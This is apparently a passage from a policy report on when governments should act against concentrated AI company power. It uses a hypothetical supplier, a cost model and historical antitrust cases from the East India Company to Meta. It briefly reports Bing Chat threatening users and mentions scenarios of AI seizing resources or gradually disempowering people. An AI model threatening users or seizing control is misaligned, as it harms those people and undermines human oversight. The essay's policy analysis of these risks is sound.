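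If Larkfield joined the White House accord, it would hire an auditor and form a board committee. The October reporting requirement would also apply, but Larkfield would have no incident to report.

Larkfield therefore meets every size threshold but gives no authority a reason to intervene. The size rules are still useful because they give governments information about the company's models that they would otherwise lack. That information doesn't show whether the hospitals could leave Larkfield, so an official would have to ask the hospitals.

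## Should governments wait for visible harm or act earlier?

A government that waits for visible harm may be too late to correct the problem, but one that acts early may act on a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess.

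Concentrated power makes this choice difficult. Larkfield, the hypothetical supplier that breaks no law, has injured nobody, so a government that waited for injuries would never act against it. But a government that acted anyway would have to explain what the company had done wrong.

### Uncertain harms and missing evidence

Many people who favour waiting think nobody yet knows enough about AI's dangers to legislate against them. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for practices "rooted in science and fact". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants new rules only after researchers understand AI's "marginal risks", the dangers it adds to those of ordinary software. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced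 AI are meaningless, because there are no past cases to check them against.

This argument has some force against forecasts of extreme power concentration. No AI company has taken over a government, and the published probabilities rest largely on gut feeling.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, collects these views and argues in response that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies hold much of it and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also tend to study harms they can measure in a laboratory, which excludes most effects on society.

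Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. In 1965 a doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". The resemblance is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that people who call for more evidence about AI are wrong or insincere.

Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that waiting for evidence makes sense only if someone is collecting it. Outsiders know about companies' unreleased models mostly from what the companies disclose, so a government that requires no disclosure could wait indefinitely. They therefore want the first AI rules to produce evidence. This proposal narrows the disagreement, but Casado could accept it and still oppose any limit on what companies may do.

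### Mistakes that last

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, makes a stronger case for waiting. "Regulation invites path dependency," he told 80,000 Hours, meaning that early choices make some later ones much harder. Ball doesn't know whether AI companies will end up like utilities, selling much the same product, or like Standard Oil. He thinks governments can take only small steps until that is clearer.

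Ball also worries about private power. He said an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". He hopes open-weight models will spread the technology widely, and fears that badly designed rules would hurt those models and so bring about the concentration everyone wanted to avoid. In 2026 he joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. He gave the 80,000 Hours interview before that, but his new employer is relevant when he makes the same case now.

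Rules can also burden small rivals more than the companies whose power worries people. Suppose a law costs every developer $10 million a year. That would be less than 0.02% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $50 million a year. The start-up might give up, leaving Anthropic with one fewer competitor.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, suggests asking where a risk comes from and whether the proposed rule targets that source. For Larkfield, the risk comes from contracts that customers can't leave, a private model that nobody outside the company can examine, and unusual access to ministers. Requiring a licence for every AI model would do little about these and would burden Larkfield's three rivals.

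These are good reasons to write narrow rules, and legislators can avoid some of the damage. The Californian and New York laws already reserve their heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. Legislators can also give a law an expiry date and require a study of whether it works, but Lawfare found in 2026 that many state AI laws lacked both an expiry date and adequate support for collecting data on their effects.

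Doing nothing also has lasting effects. While a legislature waits, hospitals sign contracts, ministries retire their old software and investors build data centres for the leading companies. A later legislature would have to work around these changes, just as it would have to work around a bad law.

### Letting competition do the work

If rivals keep up with the leading company, its customers can leave and its power may never become dangerous. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by at most a few months. Events in 2026 partly support this optimism, since OpenAI won customers back after falling behind and the Pentagon replaced Claude with rival models.

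But competition among developers doesn't restrain the cloud companies that supply them all, and rival developers can still lobby together for rules that suit them. A lead of a few months between developers could also matter much more if AI speeds up AI research. Relying on competition is reasonable while it lasts, provided that somebody monitors it.

### Public consent

Ball also thinks that a democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what the people want. After visible harm, officials know what to fix, and voters have a reason to accept the downsides of fixing it. The White House followed this pattern in October 2026, when it made incident reporting mandatory ten days after announcing a voluntary accord.

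Voters can also consent to rules before a disaster. They can hear the arguments, elect legislators who favour action and remove them if the rules turn out badly. Consent given just after a disaster may be less considered, because frightened people will accept measures they would otherwise reject. If a company's influence never causes a disaster, the public may never be prompted to demand rules.

Ball makes an exception for well-defined threats. He approves of the government's early work on post-quantum cryptography, because mathematicians had shown in advance that a large quantum computer could break existing codes. In December 2026 the resulting standards also turned out to be useful against the flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had found. That was partly luck, but it shows that early preparation can help even against an unexpected danger.

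### Governments that act on suspicion

Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about the powers that a frightened government would claim. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it does three things:

- restricts activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated it
- restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration

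They expect such powers to grow. A government that wanted to stop dangerous abilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. They cite the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as an early example of such control.

The most serious argument for waiting is probably that a government able to punish a company for what it might do can also punish it for criticising the president. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, accepts part of this argument, though she is much more worried about AI companies. She told Qureshi in December 2025 that government oversight of AI developers might prevent a coup by a company but make it easier for officials to abuse their position.

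Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. They have cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind, but the idea also applies to concentrated power. A ministry is resilient if it has a second supplier and staff who can still do the work, and it can build that resilience without finding that Larkfield has misbehaved. This is also early action, and it gives officials very little new power over companies.

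Governments that wait for visible harm may still become overbearing. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that a government caught unprepared could respond with rules that are too harsh, or so badly designed that they harm the industry without helping the public.

### Why late correction may fail

Power may accumulate without any moment when everyone can see that something has gone wrong. Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections. Political parties use AI systems from large technology companies to help choose candidates, and the systems are biased towards people who approve of those companies. Almost nobody has a job, so voters choose whoever offers the best state payments. A small group decides foreign policy and investment. The constitution is unchanged, and voters did not lose control on any identifiable day.

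Hadshar concedes that nearly everyone would lose in such a world and so would have reason to prevent it, but she doubts whether people would notice in time and manage to act together. She also says that if AI stopped improving now, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that work on preventing coups is urgent because a coup may be unstoppable by the time anyone sees it. But he thinks much of the work on a slow loss of influence can wait, because people will have time to study it as it happens and better AI to help them.

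Davidson's argument is persuasive if people keep the ability to respond, but they may lose that ability as fast as they learn. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a loss of control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. As AI takes over more of the work, switching it off becomes more expensive. The benefits agency in the earlier example became dependent in this way, without anyone deceiving it.

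Institutions can also weaken in ways that make problems harder to correct. A legislature that relies on companies for its facts, or a regulator whose best staff have left for industry, will be slower to recognise a problem and less able to act on it. Waiting while this happens changes who eventually makes the decision and how well informed they are.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for technology in general. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, and by the time the need is apparent, change has become slow, difficult and expensive. Cities could have chosen different street plans when cars were rare, but few people at that point could have predicted traffic jams.

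People often cite Collingridge's dilemma in favour of early regulation, but it is equally a warning that early regulators know too little about the technology they are regulating. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) notes that Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was insurmountable and favoured governance that adapts to new evidence. One way to do that is to keep decisions easy to reverse. For example, a hospital that insists on a contract it can leave doesn't have to predict whether Larkfield will become dangerous.

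*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives another reason to expect delay to be harmful. In closely connected systems, one failure can cause others, so the harm from delay often multiplies, whereas the burden of early safeguards usually just adds up. If AI in a power grid fails, for example, the damage can spread to hospitals and telephone networks. How far this applies depends on how closely AI systems are connected to other systems, which varies widely.

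Some lawyers would apply the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a grave danger does not justify inaction. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the threat AI may pose to humanity's survival could in theory require precautionary regulation under international law. Winter and Bullock reject the strictest version of the principle, which bans anything not proven safe, because it ignores the harm a ban can do. Under the European Union's version, regulators weigh the drawbacks of acting against those of not acting.

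The precautionary principle is less helpful for concentrated power than for pollution, because caution applies to governments as well as companies. Someone who fears giving a company too much power without proof that it is safe should also fear giving a government too much power without such proof.

### Sudden and accumulated catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A "decisive" catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. In an "accumulative" catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

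Her example of accumulation is set in 2040. AI-made falsehoods have polluted public debate, surveillance is everywhere, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. People have learned to live with each of these. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that nobody trusts can't restore order or cooperate with one another.

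Waiting for visible harm could fail for both decisive and accumulative catastrophes. In a decisive catastrophe, the first visible harm is the catastrophe itself, so governments have no later chance to intervene. An accumulative one causes plenty of visible harm for years, but no single instance seems serious enough to justify a strong response.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

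Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions well enough to predict anything. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, though she accepts that researchers don't yet know which signals would warn of an approaching collapse. Until they do, her theory is a good reason for governments to invest in monitoring, but it doesn't help them much in deciding when to intervene.

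*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. American politics in 2026 partly supports this, since many communities opposed data centres and most candidates backed by AI super PACs in competitive races lost. But people objected mainly to data centres, which are easy to see. No comparable movement opposed ministries' dependence on AI suppliers or companies' private use of their best models.

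Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself provoke a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity". A government that relied on public reaction to correct the companies might therefore get a much more violent correction than it wanted.

Kasirzadeh's account only partly fits private power, because a company could gain lasting control over a society even while its hospitals and ministries worked better every year. But her advice about oversight still applies. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Such a network would address the risk that several authorities might each hold a file on Larkfield but nobody would combine them.

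### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without a coup, a collapse or even a plan. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also need people's labour, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

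AI could make companies and governments less dependent on ordinary people. Workers receive around 60% of American GDP and consumers account for around 70% of spending, so companies currently have to pay workers and please customers. If AI did most of the work, most wages would disappear, and people without other income would matter less as customers. Governments that taxed AI profits would depend less on their citizens, as some oil-rich states already do. They could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, with automated forces that might not refuse.

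Checks between these institutions might not help. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company can use its wealth to change policy in ways that make it richer. Attempts to repair one institution can also strain another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could meet their basic needs, but they would depend on the state and have less bargaining power.

The argument favors acting early, because governments that waited would have less reason to listen to the people harmed by the time they acted. But Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing the outcome, so their paper supports early research more strongly than any particular early law.

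Davidson doubts that all of humanity would lose power. People would still own the companies and data centres and receive the income from them, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems themselves earned. If AI reliably does what people intend, he guesses that everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. This is hardly reassuring for anyone worried about private power, because Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence and disputes only whether the owners would lose theirs too.

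David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, answered in an interview with Wiblin that owners can lose control too. The English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Matthew Barnett, in an online reply to Kulveit's post about the paper, used the same history to argue that losing relative power need not be bad, since few people regret the aristocracy's decline. But the aristocrats lost ground to a much larger group of people, which is the opposite of what would happen if influence passed from the public to a few companies.

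A simpler objection is that people will still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers what would happen if corporations run by AI agents became rich, and it relies on people's continued power to elect representatives and regulate AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues, however, that institutions protect the weaker party only while the stronger one needs it or would lose too much from a conflict. The paper is about AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to companies. Larkfield obeys court orders because it needs its staff, bank accounts and customers. In 2026 every AI company needs all of these, so voting still gives people a great deal of power over them.

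Also, most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe has not happened. Kapoor and Narayanan note that US unemployment is below 5%, and that employment and wages have been rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that delegating work to AI is disempowering only if people lose any realistic way to reverse it, such as another supplier, the right to make the final decision, or an institution that can change the arrangement.

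### A simple model

A little arithmetic shows what both sides have to believe. Suppose a government can remove a danger by acting now, at a cost of C. If it waits, it learns whether the danger is real, which has a probability of p. If the danger is real, the government then pays a later cost, C′, and its late action works with a probability of q. If late action fails, society suffers a harm of H. The average cost of waiting is

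p[C′ + (1 − q)H].

In one example, the danger has a 10% chance of being real, and acting now would cost $20 billion. If the government waits and the danger is real, acting later would cost $30 billion, and failing to fix the problem would add $1,000 billion in harm. If q is the probability that acting later would work, the expected cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is 0.1 × [30 + (1 − q) × 1,000], or 3 + 100(1 − q). This is less than 20 only if q exceeds 0.83. So even though the danger is probably not real, the government should wait only if it is more than 83% confident that it could still fix the problem later.

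The answer changes a lot with the numbers, and nobody has good data on any of them:

| Change to the example | When waiting costs less |
|---|---|
| None | If late action works more than 83% of the time |
| The danger has a 5% chance of being real | If late action works more than 63% of the time |
| The danger has a 1% chance of being real | Always |
| The harm is 100 instead of 1,000 | Always |
| The harm is 10,000 | If late action works more than 98% of the time |
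| Late action costs 200 instead of 30 | Never |

The rows with a 1% chance and a harm of 100 match how many advocates of waiting see the world. In the row with a late cost of 200, delay multiplies costs, as it may in closely connected systems. Waiting then costs at least as much as acting now, even if late action never fails.

The model assumes that a government that waits will find out for certain whether the danger is real, but it may not if power accumulates without a visible turning point. The model also ignores that a government that acts early can learn too, and can repeal a rule it doesn't need. Suppose the early rule costs 2 a year for ten years, and after three years everyone can see whether the danger is real. If legislators repeal the rule when the danger turns out not to be real, its average cost falls from 20 to 7.4, and late action would have to work about 96% of the time for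 waiting to be better. If they never repeal anything, as Ball fears, the cost stays at 20.

The model also omits partial measures. Suppose late action would work only 60% of the time, and waiting therefore costs 43. If the government spends 2 now on trained staff and better information, and this raises the chance of success to 90%, the total cost falls to 15, which is less than the cost of either waiting unprepared or acting fully now.

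The calculation also leaves out harm done by the state. If the government's new powers carry a 2% chance of an abuse that causes a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from acting now rises from 20 to 40, and waiting becomes better if late action works more than 63% of the time. A government could also abuse powers it takes later, in a crisis, so waiting carries this risk too.

Finally, early action might not work. If it prevents the harm only 70% of the time, late action needs to work just over 53% of the time for waiting to be better. A vague law that misses the source of the danger could easily work less than 70% of the time.

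### Positions between the extremes

Few people hold either extreme. The physicist Max Tegmark is near one end. In a debate hosted by Shapira, he argued that developers of superintelligence should first have to show independent scientists that its benefits outweigh its harms, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer is near the other end. According to Winter and Bullock's summary, he wants governments to enforce existing law and help the industry set voluntary standards.

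Neither position works well for Larkfield. Scientists can test a drug before anyone sells it, but no test could show that a company will not become too powerful, because that depends on its customers and rivals. Thierer's approach would leave Larkfield alone, since the company breaks no existing law.

Some people would have governments act on evidence of AI capability. Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported SB 53, its milder successor, in 2025, partly because OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, convinced him that AI was about to improve quickly. He also pointed out, fairly, that no catastrophe had occurred in the meantime that SB 1047 would have prevented. But a year without a disaster is limited evidence. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it exploded.

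Testers can measure capability before anyone is hurt, but a model's test scores say little about how much power its owner has.

Dependence is a better guide to power. A government could act when important customers can no longer realistically leave, whatever the supplier has done. Officials can estimate dependence by asking a hospital, for example, how long switching would take and what it would cost. But dependence is common and often harmless. Every hospital depends on its electricity company, and people accept this because regulators limit what the company can do.

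There is a case for governments to act when an AI company is no longer accountable, since lack of accountability is closest to the real complaint about private power. This standard is also the hardest to apply fairly. An official who decides which companies are unaccountable might start with those that criticise the government, so an independent regulator or a court would need to make the decision.

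Winter and Bullock argue for "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy rules for now while building the expertise, access to information and legal authority to regulate later. They argue that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts only once the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. They would spend almost any amount of money on these preparations, even if any given measure had a 95% chance of being wasted.

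In the model, preparation is attractive under most assumptions because it raises the chance that late action works. But Winter and Bullock focus mainly on public safety and national security. A well-staffed agency designed around those concerns could know a great deal about Larkfield's models and still have no authority over the company's influence.

Waiting for visible harm and acting earlier are compatible policies. A government can ask for information on weak evidence, because a mistaken request does little damage and is easy to withdraw. It should have much stronger evidence before it blocks a model or breaks up a company. Many disputes about timing arise because people mean different interventions by "act".

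### The facts in dispute

People who agree about the value of democracy still disagree about when to act, largely because they expect different things to happen.

Researchers disagree about how fast AI will spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for reducing uncertainty and building resilience, and think drastic intervention could make matters much worse. They expect companies and agencies to take a long time to reorganise their work around AI, which would leave time to respond. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, dependence that might have taken decades to develop could develop in a few years.

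They also disagree about whether competitors will stay close to the leading company. If rivals and open-weight models remain a few months behind, and a lead of that length doesn't become more valuable, customers will usually have alternatives. If one company pulls far ahead, waiting for visible harm becomes much riskier.

The two sides also disagree about whether governments can correct their own mistakes. Ball expects bad rules to persist, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect emergency powers to grow, while people who favour early action tend to think that legislatures and courts can correct such mistakes. Both sides can cite the Anthropic case, because one court ruled against the Pentagon and another sided with it.

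The model depends most on whether late correction works. The Pentagon needed about seven months to leave Anthropic, but it had several alternatives and plenty of money. Nobody has tested whether a health service could do the same, or whether a legislature could still restrain a company that its ministries couldn't do without. The best available evidence on how often late action succeeds is governments' record with powerful private companies in the past.

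## What happened when governments acted early or late against private power in the past?

Six well-known confrontations between governments and powerful companies span about 250 years. In each, how the company grew matters less than when officials noticed its power, what finally made them act, how long that took and what they achieved.

### The East India Company

In 1600 Queen Elizabeth I gave the East India Company, a group of London merchants, a monopoly on English trade with Asia. For about 150 years the company mainly traded goods. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey and put an ally, Mir Jafar, in his place. Eight years later the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect Bengal's taxes, so a firm owned by shareholders in London was taxing millions of people in India.

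British politicians soon took notice of the East India Company. In 1767 Parliament inquired into its affairs and made it pay the Treasury £400,000 a year, which gave the government a stake in the company's revenue. Many members of Parliament also owned shares in the company.

The East India Company's share price began to collapse in 1769, and famine struck Bengal in 1770. Parliament intervened only after a banking crisis in 1772 left the company unable to pay its debts and it asked for a loan. The Regulating Act of 1773 limited the company's dividends and created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta. The act worked badly, so in 1784 Parliament put a board of ministers in charge of the company's political and military decisions and condemned wars of conquest. The company still annexed much of Mysore, the Maratha lands, Sindh and Punjab. It lost its monopoly on trade with India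 in 1813 and stopped trading altogether after 1833, but the Crown took over its territories only in 1858, after a huge rebellion.

The East India Company is the clearest example of a private firm overpowering governments. It overpowered Indian states, and the British government eventually restrained it. Indians had no vote under either the company or the Crown, so the Crown's takeover moved power from shareholders to ministers without making it accountable to the people being ruled.

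### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. By about 1880 it controlled roughly 90% of American oil refining, which it achieved by buying rivals and winning secret discounts from the railways. New York legislators held hearings on those discounts in 1879. The company's general counsel later thought that governments were powerless against such combinations. "You might as well endeavor to stay the formation of the clouds," he said (quoted in Wu, 2023, *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*).

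Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890 and Ohio's supreme court ruled against Standard Oil in 1892, but by 1899 the company's owners had regrouped under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was more favorable. The federal government sued in 1906, after the journalist Ida Tarbell had exposed the company's methods and Theodore Roosevelt had made the trusts a political issue. The government's lawyers filed about 12,000 pages of evidence covering 40 years of business, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil v. United States* (2025). A federal court ordered the company broken up in 1909, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the decision in 1911, 32 years after the 1879 hearings in New York.

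By the time the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, new oil fields and new rivals had already cut the company's share of refining to about two-thirds. The breakup produced 34 companies, but Rockefeller held shares in all of them and grew richer as the shares rose in price. The Court also read the Sherman Act as banning only an "unreasonable or undue restraint of trade" (syllabus, *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. United States*, 1911), so later governments would have more to prove.

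### AT&T and its patents

AT&T ran most of America's telephone network, known as the Bell System. It argued that one company could run the network more cheaply than several, and that its long-distance profits kept local calls cheap. Its local companies bought their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. Officials had been uneasy about AT&T for decades. *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, mentions a 1930 antitrust suit over patent agreements with radio manufacturers.

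In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, alleging that AT&T shut other manufacturers out of the market. No disaster had prompted the suit. In 1952 the president of Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, asked the defense secretary to help get the case suspended until the Korean War ended, but the attorney general refused. After a change of administration, Justice Department officials suggested that they would drop the breakup if AT&T conceded something that let the department save face, according to History of Computer Communications.

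The US government and AT&T settled their antitrust case in 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. The settlement opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measures the settlement's effect by comparing Bell's patents with closely matched patents that belonged to other companies. Patents cite the earlier work they build on, so the paper counts how often other companies cited each group. If the settlement had made no difference, citations to both groups should have followed the same path after 1956.

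Watzinger and colleagues reported in a 2017 summary that other companies' citations to Bell's patents rose by 17% in the first five years. That was about 1,000 extra citations, or one for every eight patents. Young companies, small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. The team roughly estimated that the additional inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion.

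Almost none of the resulting innovation was in telecommunications, the industry that the government had set out to open. Bell's local companies still refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made, so a rival could use Bell's patents for free and still have nobody to sell to. In other industries, Bell owned patents but did not control the customers, so free access to the patents was enough to spur innovation.

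This is the best evidence from any of the six cases because it uses a matched comparison, though it measures invention rather than power. It also can't fully separate the effects of the free patents from those of the ban on entering other industries, since both began at the same time.

The lenient settlement drew heavy criticism, and the Justice Department sued again in 1974. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"* recounts that this time AT&T's lawyers produced a Defense Department paper warning that a breakup would harm national security. AT&T still agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, and did so in 1984, 35 years after the first attempt to break it up. Local bills rose, and the local companies later began to merge. In 2005 one of them bought AT&T.

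### IBM

IBM dominated office machines before it dominated computers. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case over how it leased its equipment. The Justice Department had accused it of controlling 90% of the American tabulating machine business, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting. The government estimated that IBM took about 70% of the revenue from general-purpose computers in the 1960s. The company sold hardware and software together at a single price, so independent software companies had little room to grow.

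IBM's rivals complained about it for years, and one, Control Data, sued in 1968. The Justice Department sued on 17 January 1969, the last business day of the Johnson administration, and asked the court to break up IBM. The trial began six years later and lasted another six. IBM called 856 witnesses. In January 1982 the Reagan administration dropped the case, which had cost taxpayers as much as $13.4 million, according to *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position* (Feder, 1982).

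William Baxter, the official who dropped the 1969 case against IBM, did not deny that the company might be a monopoly. He said it had won its market share "in an entirely legal way", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995). Larkfield, the invented supplier that breaks no law, could offer the same defense.

Many lawyers regard the antitrust case against IBM as a fiasco. Stapp (2020), in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, argues that it was out of date before the trial began. But Wu thinks it changed the computer industry without a verdict, because IBM behaved more cautiously under government scrutiny. In late 1968 IBM's general counsel warned that the company would lose if it had to defend selling hardware and software together. Its chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., decided to separate them, hoping to avoid a lawsuit. In June 1969 IBM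 began offering 17 programs separately, and an independent software industry developed over the following decade.

The threat of a lawsuit probably led IBM to separate its software when it did, though software might have become a separate business eventually. Some economists once argued that IBM did this to save money, but Watson's autobiography and other insiders' recollections now make the legal explanation much more likely.

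Wu's evidence on the personal computer is weaker. When IBM launched its PC in 1981, it let Microsoft sell the operating system to other manufacturers. Wu suspects IBM did this partly because it feared antitrust trouble. But the first head of the PC team said he used other companies' parts to save time, and Wu accepts that speed was the main reason for the open design.

Besides incurring legal fees, the lawsuit also restricted how IBM worked. Lawyers decided what its managers could say in meetings, and its developers could not buy competitors' machines to study them. Levy and Weizer argue in *System Error* that the suit raised computer prices, which is plausible if it made IBM, the largest seller, compete less hard.

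### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook bought Instagram, a two-year-old photo-sharing app, in 2012. The FTC reviewed the deal and allowed it. Stopping the purchase would have been easy at that point, but officials would have had to predict what a small app might become.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an antitrust investigation into Facebook, now called Meta, in 2019, amid public anger at technology companies over privacy and their political influence. It sued at the end of 2020, arguing that Facebook had preserved a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram and WhatsApp before they could become serious rivals.

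In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in November 2025, 13 years after it bought Instagram. The ruling depended largely on timing. Boasberg held that the FTC had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, whether or not it had one in 2012 or 2020. The agency argued that a past violation could still be doing harm. Boasberg replied that letting it sue on that basis "might be a sensible statutory scheme", but that Congress had not enacted one.

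Boasberg's first two opinions in the case, in 2021 and 2022, did not mention TikTok. By 2025 the market had changed. Posts from friends took up only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. Mostly they watched short videos by strangers, as they would on TikTok or YouTube. Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in the market if TikTok and YouTube were both included. Its share was 54% if only TikTok was added, which was still too low for a monopoly under earlier rulings.

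Supporters of waiting can fairly point out that a new competitor brought the competition the FTC wanted a court to restore. But Meta still owns Instagram, and nobody knows what Instagram would have become on its own. The delay made that question harder to answer and the case harder to win.

The FTC argued on appeal in May 2026 that the judge should have asked whether Meta was a monopoly when the agency sued, and more than two dozen state attorneys general backed the appeal, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The agency was still pursuing the appeal in October.

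### Large banks and the systemically important institution

Banks grow through mergers and by lending to one another, so one large failure can bring down others. American officials knew this by 1984, when they rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, and the phrase "too big to fail" entered politics. But Congress did not pass general rules for such firms until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, 26 years later. By then, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed and the government had rescued the insurer AIG in the crash of 2008.

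The act made a financial firm's size and its ties to other firms reasons to supervise it before anything had gone wrong. Any bank with more than $50 billion in assets automatically faced stricter rules, such as holding more capital to absorb losses and planning for its own orderly closure. For insurers and other firms that aren't banks, the act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), which the Treasury secretary chairs. FSOC can place such a firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree. Under FSOC's (2023) guidance, the test is whether the firm's "material financial distress or activities" could threaten the country's financial stability. A firm that meets this test is known as a systemically important financial institution. FSOC doesn't have to show that the firm broke a law, abused its customers or dominated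 a market.

FSOC designated four such firms: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in 2014. All four had lost the designation by the end of 2018, in different ways.

GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, sold more than half its assets to escape supervision, and FSOC released it in 2016. The category should work this way, by giving firms a reason to become less dangerous. MetLife challenged its designation in court, and a federal judge cancelled it in 2016, partly because FSOC had not assessed how likely the company was to get into financial trouble or what supervision would cost it. The next administration dropped the government's appeal, and FSOC released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

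FSOC selected no firm for designation in this category between December 2019 and July 2024, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), a review by the inspectors general of the financial agencies. The committee responsible for designations never met in that period, although its charter required it to meet quarterly. The audit found that other committees had monitored risks, so officials had not necessarily neglected their duties. In March 2026 FSOC proposed guidance that would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation", according to Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026).

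Rules for banks loosened too. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, was below the new threshold when it failed in March 2023. Regulators then began changing the rules again to bring banks above $100 billion back under similar requirements, which Venable's *Tinker, Tailor, Banker, FSOC Designation* (2023) describes as tinkering. Early supervision lasts only while officials are willing to defend it, and after a decade without a crisis it looks unnecessary, whether or not it prevented one.

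### How often did late action work?

The table counts from a date by which officials clearly knew about each company's power. Other historians might reasonably choose different dates.

| Case | Officials knew by | What prompted action | Result | Years from knowledge to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
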